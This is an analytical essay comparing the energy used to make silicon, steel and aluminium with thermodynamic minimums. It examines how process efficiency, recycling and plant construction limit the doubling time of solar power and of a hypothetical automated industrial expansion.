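Slag and gas treatments remove boron more effectively, but the product typically remains hundreds of times less pure than polysilicon. This less pure silicon has almost disappeared from the market. In the association's roadmap, rods and granules make up all of China's 2024 market. As solar cells have become more efficient, a small loss of output from impure silicon costs more than cheaper purification saves, because the loss also wastes part of the glass, frames and land.

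### From polysilicon to wafers

Solar cells are made from wafers, which are thin slices of a single silicon crystal. To grow the crystal, a furnace melts polysilicon and slowly pulls a rod of solid silicon up from the surface. The average Chinese plant used 22.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of squared-off crystal in 2024. Melting the silicon takes less than one kilowatt-hour per kilogram, and the silicon releases that heat as it freezes, so nearly all of the electricity goes to keeping the furnace hot while the crystal grows. From 2027, Chinese law will limit existing plants to the equivalent of 21 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and set the best grade at 15.5, as TaiyangNews' *China Tightens Energy Standards For Solar Manufacturing* reports.

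Sawing uses little electricity but wastes a lot of silicon. One kilogram of crystal yields about 69 wafers of a common type, which are 182 millimetres wide and 0.13 millimetres thick and weigh about 10 grams each. About 31 per cent of the crystal is therefore lost, mostly as sawdust, and all the energy used to produce that silicon is wasted. Each kilogram of squared crystal also takes 1.06 kilograms of polysilicon to make, and each kilogram of polysilicon takes 1.07 kilograms of furnace silicon.

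| Step | Silicon needed per kg of wafers, kg | Delivered energy, kWh per kg of wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Arc furnace | 1.64 | 39 |
| Purification in a rod plant | 1.53 | 92 |
| Crystal growing | 1.45 | 32 |
| Sawing | 1.45 | 8 |
| Total, quartz to wafer | | about 170 |

The total energy use is 20 times the minimum for making silicon from quartz, compared with about three times the minimum for steel or aluminium. Purification, crystal growing and sawing account for more than three-quarters of this energy, although their combined minimum is close to zero. Unlike in smelting, the need to break strong chemical bonds doesn't limit how far their energy use could fall. The energy goes into keeping rods and melts hot for days, boiling the same liquid many times and processing silicon that ends up as dust.

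Existing technology could close part of this gap. Making silicon as granules instead of rods and using crystal furnaces of the best Chinese grade would cut the total by 30 per cent, to about 120 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which is still 14 times the minimum. Thinner wafers would also save energy per wafer, though not per kilogram of silicon. Cutting wafers to 0.11 millimetres yields about 77 per kilogram of crystal instead of 69, so each wafer needs 10 per cent less silicon, even though the saw turns a larger share of the crystal into dust.

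## Why the gaps differ and why they persist

The ratio of energy used to minimum energy ranges from less than 2 for some proposed cells to tens of thousands for purifying silicon. The table gives delivered energy in kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. "Est." marks a figure from a model or calculation rather than working plants.

| Process | Minimum | Best plants | Average or estimate | Ratio to minimum | Largest loss |
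|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, blast furnace and hot rolling | 1.85 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 3.3 | Coke, sinter and steel left to cool |
| Steel, natural gas and arc furnace | 1.85 | – | 4.3–4.5 est. | 2.3–2.4 | Heat lost in converting the gas |
| Steel, hydrogen and arc furnace | 1.85 | – | 5.3–5.7 est. | 2.9–3.1 | Excess voltage in the electrolysers |
| Steel, molten oxide electrolysis | 1.85 | – | 4.0–4.8 est. | 2.2–2.6 | Excess voltage |
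| Steel, electrolysis in water, then melting | 1.85 | – | 3.3–3.8 est. | 1.8–2.1 | Excess voltage |
| Alumina refining, per kg of aluminium | 0.13 | 3.8 | 5.4 | about 40 | Heat for liquid that later cools |
| Aluminium smelting, carbon anodes | 8.14 | 17.5 | 18.1 | 2.2 | Resistance of the bath |
| Aluminium smelting, inert anodes | 8.14 | – | 13.0–15.9 est. | 1.6–1.9 | Resistance of the bath |
| Silicon, arc furnace | 8.47 | 20 est. | 24 | 2.8 | Furnace gas burned without use |
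| Silicon, molten-salt electrolysis | 8.47 | – | 14–20 est. | 1.7–2.4 | Excess voltage |
| Purifying silicon, hot rods | 0.0014 | 46–51 | 55 | about 40,000 | Heat radiated by the rods |
| Purifying silicon, granules | 0.0014 | – | 30–34 | over 20,000 | Heat for distillation |

The boundaries still differ a little. Only the blast furnace figures include hot rolling, which takes about 0.6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and the best blast furnace figure is in primary energy. The inert-anode figures leave out rectifiers and other smelter equipment.

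Published ratios for steel are often lower because they leave out more of the steelworks. *Energy demand for materials in an international context* (Worrell and Carreon, 2017) finds that a modern blast furnace uses about twice the minimum energy, but this figure excludes most of the steps before and after the furnace. Use Less Group's *Taking our metal temperature* puts the efficiency of steel and aluminium production processes at 40 to 50 per cent, or a ratio of 2 to 2.5.

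A high ratio of actual to minimum energy does not always mean that a plant could save much energy. Alumina refining uses about 40 times its minimum and smelting only 2.2 times, but smelting exceeds its minimum by 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium and refining by only 5.3. Fruehan and colleagues report that plants use 1.0 to 1.4 gigajoules per tonne to cold-roll steel. This is at least 50 times the theoretical minimum, but less than 0.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

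An ironworks also looks much less efficient than a smelter for the same waste per kilogram, because iron's minimum is smaller. Heating and melting iron takes 0.35 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or 19 per cent of the minimum for making it. Molten aluminium leaves the cell with about the same heat, 0.39 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, but that is only 5 per cent of aluminium's minimum.

### Where the excess energy goes

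The losses fall into four groups: heat that plants don't recover, voltage lost to resistance and overpotential, chemical energy that leaves in gas, and energy used in steps that the chemistry doesn't require.

Unrecovered heat is the main loss in steelmaking and in purifying silicon. Some of it is hard to collect because it leaves in solids such as coke and steel slabs. Even with gases and liquids, each further gain takes more equipment than the last, because the temperature difference that drives heat through a heat exchanger shrinks as recovery improves. If two equal streams flow past each other in opposite directions, recovering 90 per cent of the heat takes nine times the exchanger area needed to recover half, and recovering 95 per cent takes nineteen times.

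Excess voltage is the largest loss in aluminium production. Making aluminium from bauxite takes 24.0 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which is 15.8 above the minimum. About 9.0 of that is electricity the smelter uses beyond what the reaction needs. Mining, refining and anode making add 5.8, and anode carbon that burns in air or crumbles adds the last 1.0.

The silicon furnace uses 15.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram more than the minimum, and about 9.8 of that is chemical energy in carbon or carbon monoxide that burns without helping to split the quartz. Steelworks produce similar gases but use most of them. Fruehan and colleagues estimate that the off-gases of a steelworks with coke ovens can hold 6 to 10 gigajoules per tonne of steel, or 1.7 to 2.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which is roughly equal to or greater than the minimum for making iron.

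The chemistry doesn't require coke making, sintering, reheating slabs, refining alumina or turning silicon into a chloride and back, but a company can't leave these steps out because its equipment depends on them. For example, an aluminium cell fed with bauxite instead of refined alumina would produce metal full of iron and silicon. Avoiding the energy lost in these steps usually means replacing the whole process.

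### Speed against efficiency

An electrolysis cell running at exactly its minimum voltage would make no metal, because the reaction would run backwards as fast as forwards. Raising the voltage starts a net current, but the extra energy turns into heat, mostly through resistance and overpotential. A third loss, from the slow supply of material to the electrodes, is negligible in alkaline electrolysers, according to *Modeling, scientific computing and optimal control for renewable energy systems with storage* (2022).

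The resistance loss per kilogram of metal is proportional to the current density, the current per square metre of electrode. Doubling the current density therefore doubles both the metal made per square metre and the energy lost to resistance per kilogram. Overpotential also rises with current, steeply at first and then more slowly.

*A High Power Density, High Efficiency Hydrogen-Chlorine Regenerative Fuel Cell* (2012) measures this trade-off in a cell that can run as a battery or as an electrolyser. The cell delivered about 0.4 watts per square centimetre at 90 per cent efficiency. It could deliver just over 1 watt, but only at about 56 per cent efficiency. If a fixed resistance were the only loss, the cell would deliver 2.7 times as much power at 56 per cent efficiency as at 90, which is close to the measured increase of at least 2.5 times. Treating the losses as a simple resistance is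 therefore a reasonable approximation for a good cell.

For iron, *Molten Air* (2013), a battery paper that also reports iron electrolysis in molten lithium carbonate, found a larger effect. Cutting the current from 4 amperes to 0.25 lowered the voltage by 2 volts. If each iron atom takes three electrons, that saves at least 2.9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, which is more than the minimum energy needed to make iron, but the cell makes iron about 16 times more slowly. Current efficiency peaked at 93 per cent at 0.5 amperes, rather than at the lowest current.

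The alkaline iron-plating cell can be used to calculate how the trade-off affects the choice of plant. The cell has a minimum of 1.25 volts and a current efficiency of 90 per cent, and it needs an extra half volt at 1,000 amperes per square metre. For this calculation, the extra voltage is assumed to be proportional to the current density, and the current efficiency is assumed to stay the same.

The cell is assumed to cost about $1,400 per square metre of electrode, including installation and other equipment. This is based on a reference figure for water electrolysers in *Economically viable CO2 electroreduction embedded within ethylene oxide manufacturing* (2020). At 10 per cent interest over ten years, each square metre costs as much per day as 12.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The last two columns add this cost to that of the electricity.

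| Current density, A/m² | Electricity, kWh/kg | Cell area to make 1 kg a day, m² | Plant cost, in kWh/kg of electricity | Electricity plus plant cost, kWh/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.20 | 0.27 | 3.36 | 5.56 |
| 500 | 2.40 | 0.13 | 1.68 | 4.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.80 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 3.64 |
| 2,000 | 3.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 4.02 |
| 4,000 | 5.20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 5.41 |

As the current approaches zero, electricity use approaches 2.0 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, but the cell area needed grows without limit. Iron is cheapest to make near 1,000 amperes per square metre, where the electricity lost to excess voltage costs about as much as the plant. Running the cells at 250 amperes per square metre would use 21 per cent less electricity, but it would take four times as many cells and make the iron about 50 per cent more expensive. Part of the gap between this cell and its minimum is therefore a deliberate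 choice to keep costs down.

Cheaper equipment would narrow the gap, but only modestly. The most economical current density varies with the square root of the equipment's price, so if cells cost a quarter as much, it would halve and electricity use would fall by only 14 per cent. *A concise tutorial review of reverse osmosis and electrodialysis* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for electrodialysis, which desalinates water with an electric current. It finds that when membranes get cheaper, a plant should install more of them and run them more slowly and efficiently. *Hybrid electrolyzer systems* (2026) reports that developers of polymer-membrane water electrolysers, a common type, now concentrate mainly on lowering their price rather than their energy use.

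Other losses, such as the heat lost from polysilicon rods, get smaller per kilogram when a plant runs faster. An aluminium cell has both kinds of loss, because a higher current increases the resistance loss but spreads the heat lost through the walls over more metal. Its energy use per kilogram is lowest at a finite speed, and even at that speed it stays above the thermodynamic minimum.

In this calculation, an industry trying to double quickly would replace the interest payments with the energy and time spent building extra cells, which would push it towards higher currents.

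### How progress slows

Long-run figures show improvement slowing in steel and aluminium. The rates below use averages for steel and polysilicon. For aluminium, only the last figure is a world average, and the earlier ones are for either the first cells or cells typical of their time.

| Product and period | Energy at start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium cells, about 1890 to 1948 | over 40 to 18.8 kWh/kg | 1.3% |
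| Aluminium cells, 1948 to 1999 | 18.8 to 13.2 kWh/kg | 0.7% |
| Aluminium cells, 2015 to 2022 | 13.4 to 13.2 kWh/kg | 0.2% |
| Steel, 1960s to 2007 | about 50 to 20.1 GJ/t | 2% |
| Steel, 2007 to 2024 | 20.1 to 20.95 GJ/t | none |
| Polysilicon rods, electricity, 2018 to 2024 | 71 to 54.5 kWh/kg | 4.3% |

The small fall in electricity use for aluminium since 2015 is uncertain, but figures for alternating current show a similar change. Worrell and Carreon give just over 14.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for 2015, and the 2022 average was 14.1. AlCircle's *The geography of green aluminium*, a trade press article, gives a range of 13 to 15 and treats the electricity source as far more important for emissions than cell design.

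The need to keep a frozen ledge on the cell walls is a more likely cause of the slowdown than the thermodynamic minimum alone, because it stops smelters saving much more heat without redesigning the cell. If the minimum alone were the cause, the excess above it might shrink at a steady rate while total energy use levelled off, but the excess has been shrinking more slowly. Measured from the 6.3 kilowatt-hours that an ideal carbon-anode cell needs, it fell by 1.7 per cent a year up to 1948, 1.2 per cent a year from then to 1999 and 0.4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022.

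The gap for steel is even harder to explain by thermodynamics. Steelmaking uses 3.3 times its minimum energy, so it is not at the limit set by the reaction, although Low-tech Magazine (2024) cites a scientific consensus that current technologies have reached their thermodynamic limits. Steelmaking may be close to the limit for works that make coke, sinter ore and let their steel cool between steps. The growing use of scrap has also made earlier progress in energy efficiency look faster than it was.

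Polysilicon has no large chemical minimum, and its energy use has fallen much faster, but its producers expect progress to slow. The Chinese industry forecasts energy use of 49 kilowatt-hours per kilogram in 2030, a fall of 1.8 per cent a year from 2024.

Old plants also slow progress. The engineer Timothy Gutowski told MIT News that materials plants are so large and expensive that owners keep them for a long time instead of replacing them with better ones. Slow growth strengthens this effect because few new plants are built. World aluminium output rose from 72.8 million tonnes in 2024 to an estimated 74 million in 2025 (USGS, 2026), and would take 42 years to double at that rate. If an industry doubled every year, half of its plants would be less than a year old, so the average plant would stay close to the best available design.

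### How much efficiency can still save

In *The Energy Required to Produce Materials*, Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues (2013) asked whether the world could halve the energy it uses to make materials by 2050 while doubling production. That would require cutting energy per tonne by 75 per cent. They studied steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium, which account for about half of the energy used in manufacturing.

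One study tested four strategies without regard to cost: using the best available technology everywhere, adopting technology still under development, recycling much more, and improving recycling itself. Together these cut energy per tonne by 50 to 56 per cent. If output doubled, even this very optimistic programme would leave total energy use at 88 to 100 per cent of its starting level.

Best available technology alone contributed less than half of the 75 per cent target, according to MIT News. Replacing one material with another wasn't easy either, because substitutes have different properties and so need different designs. Gutowski also noted that manufacturers were moving towards materials that take more energy to make.

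Later estimates are no more optimistic. Worrell and Carreon, one of whom also worked on the 2013 study, calculated that bringing all plants up to best practice would save 27 per cent of industrial energy, give or take 9 points. The saving would be about 20 per cent for steel but only 4 to 7 per cent for aluminium. Newer technology that few plants use might save a further 10 per cent in steel. The benchmarks date mostly from 2005 to 2007, so industry has probably made some of these savings already, especially in China, where companies have since closed many old plants.

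The Energy Transitions Commission's *Harnessing energy productivity for industrial competitiveness in a low carbon world* (2026) finds possible energy savings of 25 to 45 per cent by 2050 across heavy industry, aviation and shipping. Part of this comes from needing less material. For example, longer-lived products, better design and less manufacturing waste would reduce aluminium demand in 2050 from 179 million tonnes to 150 million. In steel, the extra energy needed to make hydrogen outweighs the savings in primary energy, consistent with the hydrogen route's high electricity use.

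None of these studies covers silicon, which has the largest gap. They also describe an economy that grows slowly and can recycle much of what it throws away. Two of the four strategies in the 2013 study depend on recycling, so a fast-growing industry could make little use of them.

### Scrap and the limits of recycling

Scrap metal has already had its oxygen removed, so recycling avoids the minimum energy for reduction. In theory, a company could reuse a discarded steel part without melting it, for almost no energy. Fruehan and colleagues calculate that melting scrap steel takes at least 1.27 gigajoules per tonne, or 1.33 if the furnace heats it to 1,600 °C. Dirt in the scrap and air leaking into the furnace raise this to about 1.6. At the time of their study, arc furnaces used 2.1 to 2.4 gigajoules per tonne (0.58 to 0.67 kilowatt-hours per kilogram).

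More recent figures use different boundaries for what energy they count. Worrell and Carreon give 3 to 6 gigajoules of primary energy per tonne for modern arc furnaces. If all of that were fuel burned to make electricity, at 10 megajoules of fuel per kilowatt-hour, the furnaces would receive only 1.1 to 2.2 gigajoules of electricity per tonne. The lower figure is less than the energy needed to melt the steel, so the most efficient furnaces must get part of their heat directly from fuel or from burning carbon and iron.

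Worldsteel's average for the scrap route is 9.84 gigajoules per tonne for whole sites, including rolling. Converting the electricity in that figure at the same rate gives 1.5 to 1.9 kilowatt-hours of delivered energy per kilogram, 70 to 75 per cent less than the blast furnace route. That saving is within the 60 to 80 per cent range that the Energy Transitions Commission reports for recycled steel.

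Recycling saves still more energy in aluminium, because the minimum energy for reducing it is much higher. The World Economic Forum says recycled aluminium takes 5 per cent of the energy of new metal. Metal made from bauxite takes 24.0 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so recycled metal would take 1.2. Melting aluminium takes about 0.3 in theory, so a recycling plant uses about four times its minimum. That ratio is worse than a smelter's, but the excess is less than 1 kilowatt-hour per kilogram.

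The supply of scrap depends on past production. Suppose output doubles every D years and every product lasts L years. The scrap available today comes from products made L years ago, when output was smaller by a factor of 2^(L/D). Even if companies collect and remelt all of it, scrap can supply at most this share of new production:

maximum scrap share = 2^(−L/D)

| Doubling time | Products last 5 years | Products last 10 years | Products last 30 years |
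|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 84% | 71% | 35% |
| 5 years | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 3 years | 31% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 3% | 0.1% | almost none |

The formula gives a plausible answer for today's steel industry. Low-tech Magazine reports that world steel output doubled between 2000 and 2020. At that growth rate, and assuming steel products last 35 years on average, the formula gives a maximum scrap share of 30 per cent. Scrap-fed arc furnaces make 21 per cent of the world's steel, and scrap used in the blast furnace route brings the actual scrap share to about 28 per cent. Some of that scrap is factory offcuts, which the formula leaves out because remelting them adds no metal beyond what the factories had already bought.

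Hasanbeigi and Springer report that aluminium output more than doubled between 2000 and 2024, and recycled metal makes up 36 per cent of production according to the World Economic Forum's *Aluminium industry net-zero tracker 2024* (2024). The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that recyclers collect only about 70 per cent of aluminium scrap, so better collection could raise the recycled share at today's rate of growth. If output doubled every year, better collection would barely raise that share, because there would be so little old metal to collect.

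Some products wear out sooner than others, and the short-lived ones matter most when growth is fast. If 5 per cent of the metal went into tools and parts that wore out in a year, recycling them would supply 2.5 per cent of the metal needed under yearly doubling. That would be 25 times what the formula gives for ten-year products, but still a small share.

A fast-growing industry could start by using scrap from the rest of the economy, which might supply all its needs while it was small. But with the same 20-year doubling time and 35-year product life, the steel now in use equals only about 20 years of current production. An industry that started at today's output and doubled every year would use up all of it in just under four years, even if it could dismantle every building and machine for scrap.

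Without scrap, making metal would take more energy on average. At today's recycled share, an average kilogram of aluminium takes about 15.8 kilowatt-hours. If it were all made from bauxite, it would take 24.0, or 52 per cent more. Steel would take about 18 per cent more. Better smelters would not make up the difference for aluminium, since even the modelled inert-anode retrofit would only lower the total from bauxite to about 19.5 kilowatt-hours.

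## What closing the gap would do to doubling times

Better processes shorten the energy-limited doubling time only through the part of the energy they affect. Suppose that reducing and refining materials takes a share f of the energy embodied in new equipment, and that improvements divide this part by a factor r. If nothing else changes, the payback time and the doubling time both become

1 − f(1 − 1/r)

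times as long as before. The table gives the resulting cut in the doubling time.

| Share of embodied energy, f | r = 1.25 | r = 2 | r = 3 | Materials take no energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 13% | 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 15% | 38% | 50% | 75% |

The cut in doubling time can never exceed f. Known improvements are also much smaller than the gap between current energy use and the minimum. Bringing an average blast furnace works up to the standard of the best gives r = 1.15. Inert anodes, if they perform as modelled, give 1.23 for aluminium made from bauxite, and the best Chinese methods give about 1.4 for silicon wafers. Reaching the minimum energy would mean r = 3.3 for steel, 2.9 for aluminium and 20 for wafers.

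The rule overstates the value of efficiency because it assumes that energy is the only limit on growth and that smelters and factories take no energy to build.

### If energy were free

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work. He uses US government input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together, each supplying what the others need. With 2017 production methods, output could double roughly every year.

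In a faster version of the model, factories run at emergency rates and have no equipment that exists only to serve human workers. The maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, a doubling time of about 7 months. Setting every industry's energy needs to zero raises the rate to about 1.5 a year and cuts the doubling time by just under a quarter, to 5.5 months. No improvement in smelting could cut it by more than that. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

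That result is for an economy that still burns fossil fuels. If solar panels replace them, the maximum growth rate falls to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months. A solar power industry would need 1.6 years of its own output to reproduce itself, which alone rules out doubling in less than 1.1 years. If energy were free, its source wouldn't matter, so growth would probably rise to about 1.5 a year, as it would with fossil fuels. That would cut the doubling time by about two-thirds, a much larger effect than in the fossil-fuel economy, where energy is only a modest constraint.

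These limits apply to an economy that already has the right mix of factories. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

### The payback time of today's panels

The silicon in a panel is a good test of the share rule because making wafers takes far more energy than the minimum. In *The Marginal Energy Source's Past*, Vernon puts silicon use at 2 grams per watt of peak output. This agrees with the wafer weights given earlier if it includes the silicon lost in sawing and the panels are 23 per cent efficient. About 1.3 grams per watt then ends up in the panel. At 170 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, making those wafers from quartz takes 0.22 kilowatt-hours per watt.

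At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. If dust, heat and wiring losses reduce output by a fifth, each watt of rated power yields 3.8 watt-hours a day. A panel then takes 58 days to generate the energy used to make just its wafers.

Figures for the whole system are less certain. Open Source Ecology's *The Energy Question Has an Easy Solution*, a page on an open-hardware wiki, gives a payback time of as little as half a year for large solar plants. Binder puts it at about a year for silicon panels. His input–output model, which uses 2017 tables and follows purchases up the whole supply chain, gives 1.6 years. A best case, a typical case and an economy-wide average could easily differ by this much.

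Accounting conventions may explain some of the spread. Many studies convert both the energy used to make a panel and the electricity it generates into primary energy, counting electricity as the fuel a power station would have burned to produce it. If making the panel takes only electricity, the conversion doesn't change the payback time. But if half of the energy delivered to make the panel is fuel, and each unit of electricity counts as three units of fuel, the energy to make the panel doubles while its output triples, so a payback time of one year becomes eight months.

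If a solar installation takes half a year to generate the energy used to make it, wafers account for about 32 per cent of that energy, and glass, frames, supports, inverters and assembly account for the rest. Switching to silicon granules and the best crystal furnaces would then shorten the doubling time by 9 per cent, and making wafers with the minimum energy for silicon would shorten it by 30 per cent. If the installation takes a year to generate that energy, both percentages are half as large.

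### Could robots double every year?

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology, robots able to build more robots could at first double in number about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar call their essay a rough research note, and both of their methods use prices rather than energy.

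One method of estimating doubling time compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital they held, so reproducing that capital would take about two years' output. This calculation leaves out human labour, which accounts for very roughly half of the cost. On the other hand, automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might raise output two to four times. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

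The other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. If it works around the clock and as well as the most productive people, it does six times the work of a labourer who earns $40,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories from scratch, and quickly, lengthens the payback time to one or two years, and cheaper cognitive labour then shortens it to about a year. However, the essay's appendix concludes with an initial doubling time of "a few years", which is longer than the main estimate.

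One reader of the essay objected that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself in less time than its panels take to generate the energy used to make them. Lemoine (2025) argues more broadly in *Climbing the Energy Ladder* that research on robots and growth generally ignores the energy robots need to run. In his economic model, solar panels made by robots can sustain growth, but only if they produce enough energy relative to the energy spent making them.

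The force of the objection depends on the payback time. An industry that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of 0.69 a year, and the share of its energy that must go into new panels is that rate multiplied by the payback time in years.

| Energy payback time | Energy needed for new panels when doubling yearly |
|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 35% |
| 1 year | 69% |
| 1.6 years | over 100%, so impossible |

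Yearly doubling is therefore possible with good panels, though robots, factories and everything else have to share the remaining energy. The objection is stronger against the doubling times of days or weeks that Davidson and Hadshar eventually expect. They base these on fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which can double in about six weeks. Doubling in six weeks requires a payback time of less than 61 days, and today's wafers alone account for nearly all of that. Another reader replied that no law of physics fixes the payback time at a year, since some plants, such as duckweed, double in a day or two. But duckweed doesn't generate electricity, so it is weak evidence about how fast panels could double.

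All these limits assume that industry reinvests its whole output. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson points out that today's economy reinvests only about 20 per cent, and that doublings would take five times as long at this rate. Open Source Ecology assumes that half of the energy goes into making new panels, which take half a year to generate the energy used to make them. Capacity then doubles about every eight months and grows from 1 megawatt to 20 terawatts in 17 years. Raising the reinvested share from 50 to 60 per cent would shorten the doubling time by 17 per cent, more than most of the process improvements in the earlier sections could.

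### A grid built to last one year

Binder has also designed a solar power system that takes as little energy as possible to reproduce. Every part has to last only one year. The panel is a plastic film rolled out over the ground and held down with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, produce the current. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Aluminium cables on steel towers carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres, and iron–air batteries, which turn iron into rust and back, supply power at night.

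Making the equipment for each watt of average output takes 0.25 kilowatt-hours. The cables, towers and converters account for 64 per cent of this, the batteries for 19 per cent and the panels for 17 per cent. The batteries' share includes ore reduction too, because they start out filled with hematite. Reducing it for the first time takes energy that the batteries never return, which accounts for 38 per cent of their share.

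The whole system generates as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days with today's processes, or in 3.4 days if making every material takes only the thermodynamic minimum energy. If energy for the grid's own materials were the only limit, the doubling time would fall from 7.2 to 2.4 days.

Delays reduce this gain. The energy needed to build a new grid is committed on average about 2.4 days before the grid delivers power, mostly because a solar field can't start until sunrise. With this delay included, the doubling time falls only from 8.7 to 3.7 days.

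### Counting the energy in the plants

A growing industry also has to build more smelters and factories. Binder includes them with the condition

λE + λ²K = 1

Here λ is the growth rate per day, E is the grid's payback time in days, and K measures capital energy, the energy embodied in the plants that make the grid. The first term is the share of the grid's energy output that goes into new grid equipment, and the second is the remaining share, which goes into new plants.

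An aluminium cell illustrates how K is calculated. In Binder's estimate, a cell built to last one year embodies 2,630 gigajoules, while the metal it makes in that year embodies about 62,000. The cell therefore takes 16 days to make metal that embodies as much energy as the cell itself. Aluminium contributes 3.0 days to E, and multiplying the two numbers gives about 46 square days. Summing this product over all 36 production processes gives K = 154 square days.

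The growth rate appears squared because faster growth raises the demand for cells in two ways. The industry needs more aluminium each day to extend the grid, and it also has to expand its aluminium output faster.

With E = 10.4 and K = 154, the growth rate is 0.054 a day and the doubling time is 13 days, compared with 7.2 days if plants took no energy to build. Building new plants uses 44 per cent of the energy supply, so a 10 per cent cut in E shortens the doubling time by only about 4 per cent.

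| Design | E today, days | E at the floor, days | K, square days | Doubling time today, days | With delays, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beside the panels, no storage | 1.7 | 0.4 | 77 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Factories beside the panels, with storage | 4.3 | 1.2 | 66 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 4.3 | 443 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 | 3.4 | 154 | 13 | 16 |

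Without storage, the plants stand idle at night, so the industry needs more of them. This raises K, especially with a long power line, which needs thicker cables to carry the midday peak. The delays in the last column include the time to build the plants. Most plants take two to three weeks, but an aluminium cell takes up to five because its lining has to warm up slowly. Even if materials spent twelve days in transit at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would stay below about a month for all four designs.

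### Moving the materials to their floors

The next table shows how better processes would change the doubling time of the 1,000-kilometre grid with storage. The first row is Binder's result. The others come from putting different values into his equation, and all of them ignore delays.

| Case | E, days | K, square days | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's processes | 10.4 | 154 | 12.9 |
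| Aluminium from the modelled inert-anode cell | 9.8 | 154 | 12.7 |
| Aluminium at its floor | 8.6 | 154 | 12.1 |
| All materials and plants take 20% less energy | 8.3 | 123 | 11.1 |
| All materials at the floor, K falls to a third | 3.4 | 51 | 6.3 |
| All materials at the floor, K falls to two-thirds | 3.4 | 103 | 8.3 |
| All materials at the floor, K unchanged | 3.4 | 154 | 9.9 |
| All materials at the floor, K doubles | 3.4 | 308 | 13.4 |

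Aluminium is the largest item in both E and K, but making it with the minimum energy would shorten the doubling time by less than a day. That row leaves K unchanged because a more efficient cell is not necessarily lighter. The modelled inert-anode cell saves only a few hours through efficiency, but it also makes the same amount of metal in a shell half as long. If that halved the energy embodied in each cell, K would fall to 131 and the doubling time to 12.0 days. The smaller cell would then shorten the doubling time as much as making aluminium with the minimum energy in cells of today's size.

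Making all materials with the minimum energy could halve the doubling time or slightly lengthen it, depending on how much material the plants contain. If plants weigh the same as they do now, the energy needed to make their own materials also falls to about a third, and so does K. But efficient plants usually need more equipment. With twice as much material, K is two-thirds of today's value, and with six times as much, it is double. The doubling time is no shorter than today's once K is about 85 per cent above its present value.

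Plants that approach the minimum energy could plausibly need six times as much material, because heat exchangers and electrolysis cells have to get much larger as their losses shrink. The 6.3-day case is therefore a limit that no real industry could reach.

The iron-plating cell offers a more realistic trade-off. At a quarter of its usual current, it saves 21 per cent of its energy but needs four times the equipment. If every plant in the industry made the same trade, the grid's doubling time would rise from 13 days to between 18 and 20. Doubling the current instead would use 29 per cent more energy in half as many cells, and the doubling time would stay at 12 to 13 days. So the current that makes the cheapest iron today is close to the one that would give the fastest growth, at least with plants as light as Binder assumes.

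### How reliable the inputs are

Binder's minimum energies for iron and aluminium match those calculated earlier, but his figure for silicon switching devices is too low if the devices are mostly silicon. He uses 8 megajoules per kilogram, while splitting quartz takes at least 30.5 per kilogram of silicon. Correcting this adds only about an hour to the 3.4-day payback time, because the design contains so little silicon.

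His figure for the energy needed to make these devices today matters more. It is 66 megajoules (18 kilowatt-hours) per kilogram, less than an arc furnace uses to make impure silicon. If the devices took as much energy to make as solar wafers, 170 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the grid's payback time would rise by about a day. The increase would be smaller if the devices contained a lot of copper or ceramic, and larger if they needed the higher purity that chips do.

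Steel is the larger problem. Binder assumes 13 megajoules, or 3.6 kilowatt-hours, per kilogram, compared with 6.1 for the average blast furnace works. To close the difference, scrap would have to supply more than half of the steel, and there would be far less scrap than that at this rate of growth. Hydrogen reduction would not help, and electrolysis in water is still unproven on an industrial scale. The transmission towers alone add 2.0 days to the payback time at Binder's figure and would add 3.3 days at 6.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

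For aluminium he uses 21 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, while today's average, starting from bauxite, is 24.0. Correcting the energy figures for the tower steel, aluminium and silicon together raises the payback time from 10.4 to about 13.2 days. The doubling time then rises from 12.9 to 14.3 days if K stays the same. The actual increase would be somewhat larger, because the plants also contain steel and aluminium.

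The estimates for the plants are less certain than those for the materials. Binder used the language model Claude to estimate how light each plant could be and how long it would take to build. He then compared the ten most important plants with the industries that do similar work today. Most of his plants are one to six times lighter per unit of energy that passes through them, and two are heavier. The fleet that carries the equipment to its final site is 19 times lighter, because today's trucks spend much of their time parked.

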